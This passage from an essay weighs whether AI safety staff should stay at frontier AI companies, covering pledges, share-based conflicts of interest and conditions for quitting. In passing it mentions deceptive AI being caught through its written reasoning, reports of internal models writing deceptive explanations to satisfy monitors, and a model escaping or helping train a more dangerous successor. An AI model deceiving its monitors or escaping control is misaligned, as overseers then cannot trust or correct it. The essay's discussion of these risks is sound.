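Threats also lose force if people don't carry them out. In 2018, Dean and other senior figures signed a pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that someone who signed it has three honest options: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit to having given it up, or quit. Otherwise the company learns that its ethical employees will stay whatever it does. Dean left Google by early August, though nothing public shows that the contract was the reason.

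The contract may affect extinction risk more directly. Developers can catch a deceptive AI by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Turner fears that nobody with the right training would do this in a closed military data centre, so a rogue AI would have weak oversight as well as access to powerful people.

### Is it worse than working for a tobacco company?

In a 2025 argument on LessWrong about whether employees of AI companies are evil, Drake Thomas said that working at an AI company takes less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, although it can do much more harm. Thomas works on making Anthropic's models more capable. He thinks this work lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, but he sees about a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake.

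That is a large chance to accept. If his work prevents 10,000 expected deaths when he is right, it does good on average only if it causes fewer than 30,000 when he is wrong. "Immensely harmful" work could easily cause more deaths than that, so the benefits would have to be immense too.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused him of special pleading. Miller said that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill 8 billion, and that AI staff feel morally superior only because society has not yet stigmatised their industry. His comparison leaves out the probability of extinction. A 1% risk of extinction within a decade amounts to 83 million expected deaths, close to the 80 million or so people tobacco kills in that time. Anyone who puts the risk well above 1% should therefore think that AI is the deadlier industry on average. Most people killed by tobacco chose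 to smoke, whereas hardly anyone has agreed to the risk from AI.

Thomas agreed that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one at a tobacco company, and that taking the AI job would be the worse moral failing for someone who shared Miller's beliefs. But he didn't think it made sense to judge people by a calculation whose inputs they reject. He said nineteenth-century campaigners for communism were not unusually evil, even though their cause later did great harm.

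Another commenter replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who helps elect a politician who turns out to be a sellout and causes thousands of deaths, or who works hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, should help repair the damage even if they meant well. Thomas accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many people at AI companies, but he thought most people would behave the same way in their place. The commenter answered that most people never put themselves in that place, and that those who seek powerful positions take on a duty to use them well.

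The examples about repairing damage don't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to make repairs or be compensated. An honest but mistaken employee must therefore meet their duty beforehand, by checking whether the danger is real.

Sincere disbelief can't excuse Thomas, Carlsmith, Hubinger or Marks, because they all believe the danger is serious. That excuse applies to people like the OpenAI staff Coxon describes, as long as they haven't deliberately avoided learning about the danger.

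### Shares, salaries and friends

All these arguments depend on employees' judgements about their own work, and many of these employees have a lot of money at stake. One LessWrong user asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when his job might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now because he could donate some of the money, and it would also give him security, help his family and fund his own projects. He said he might give up the shares later.

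Owning shares can create a strong conflict between an employee's finances and everyone's safety. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares, and a delay would lower the total risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but cut the share price by a tenth. The delay would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths and cost the employee $500,000. At the $10 million that American agencies assign to a life, the employee's own extra safety is worth only $10,000, so a purely selfish employee would oppose any such delay unless it lowered the risk by at least 5 percentage points. Few people are purely selfish, but everyone who owns shares has a financial incentive to oppose the delay.

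Another Anthropic employee with shares said that owning them had almost no effect on their decisions. As evidence, the employee said they had never thought about the share price while arguing for things that would cost the company money. A reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and said other sources of bias were stronger, such as friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the attraction of inside knowledge. Those may well matter more than money, but people can't tell by introspection how much any of them matters.

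Promising the money to charity doesn't entirely remove the conflict. According to another employee, Anthropic matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their holding. Someone with $10 million of shares could produce $20 million for charity by donating half. If Anthropic paused development and its shares lost half their value, the charity would get $10 million less. An unselfish employee would still have a reason to oppose the pause, and might trust it more than a selfish reason.

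Companies could pay staff in cash instead of shares. Carlsmith sees some sense in this, but points out that if only safety staff gave up their shares, with nothing in return, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs that make AI more capable. Cash doesn't solve the whole problem, because someone who depends on a high salary may also avoid making trouble.

The influence of colleagues is harder to remove. Carlsmith published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. He also plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with him. But he won't promise never to move towards his colleagues' views, since they might be right. If his estimate of the risk fell from 20% to 5% after three years there, it would be very hard to tell whether he had learned something or just absorbed the opinions around him. People who leave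 can have the same problem if their new friends are all pessimists.

### Conditions for staying

People can partly protect themselves against these biases by deciding in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith said he would leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, and that he would have a strong reason to leave if it stopped him from writing publicly as he wanted. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish his other views freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, though he gave no test for recognising when, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

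Holden Karnofsky, also speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has offered part of a test. He would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could be sure an AI was that dangerous, he would first ask what a pause would achieve. It might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or those companies might laugh and carry on. This is a sensible question for a company to ask, but it is a weak commitment for an employee, because the uncertain case is the most likely one and the decision then rests on a political judgement made under all the pressures just described.

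The positions ask quite different things of someone who stays.

| | When to leave | Speaking publicly | Work to refuse | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | If the job proves a mistake or he could do more good elsewhere | Be open about the danger and about disagreements with the company | No general rule | Accept for now and reconsider |
| Coxon | He left because the companies were racing | Call for different conditions | Training superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind | He left before he could keep any |
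| Marks | No condition given | Warn people and ask for a slower pace | No general rule, but he works on safety himself | No position given |
| Turner | When the company breaks a pledge that the employee still holds | Explain how staying fits the pledge, or give it up openly | Work that breaks the pledge | He sees them as a source of bias |

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that Anthropic's staff have a strong obligation to find out what the company is working towards, and to object if its leaders lobby against regulation. But pressure from employees makes a company safer only if the employees are right, and the other participant thought that people in AI safety often have rather arbitrary ideas about what is unacceptable. That participant also thought it had sometimes been good that staff hadn't put much pressure on Anthropic's leaders.

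By late November 2026, some employees were questioning whether their companies should keep training new models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. The most advanced internal models had reportedly written deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some employees also feared their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

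Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the roughly 10,000 people at the two companies, and anonymous accounts can't show how common these fears are. But the dispute shows a problem with resolving to quit only if the company releases an unsafe model. The company could keep the model for its own use, so the employee might never have to quit. As Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model could still escape or help train a more dangerous successor, so an employee's condition for leaving would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.
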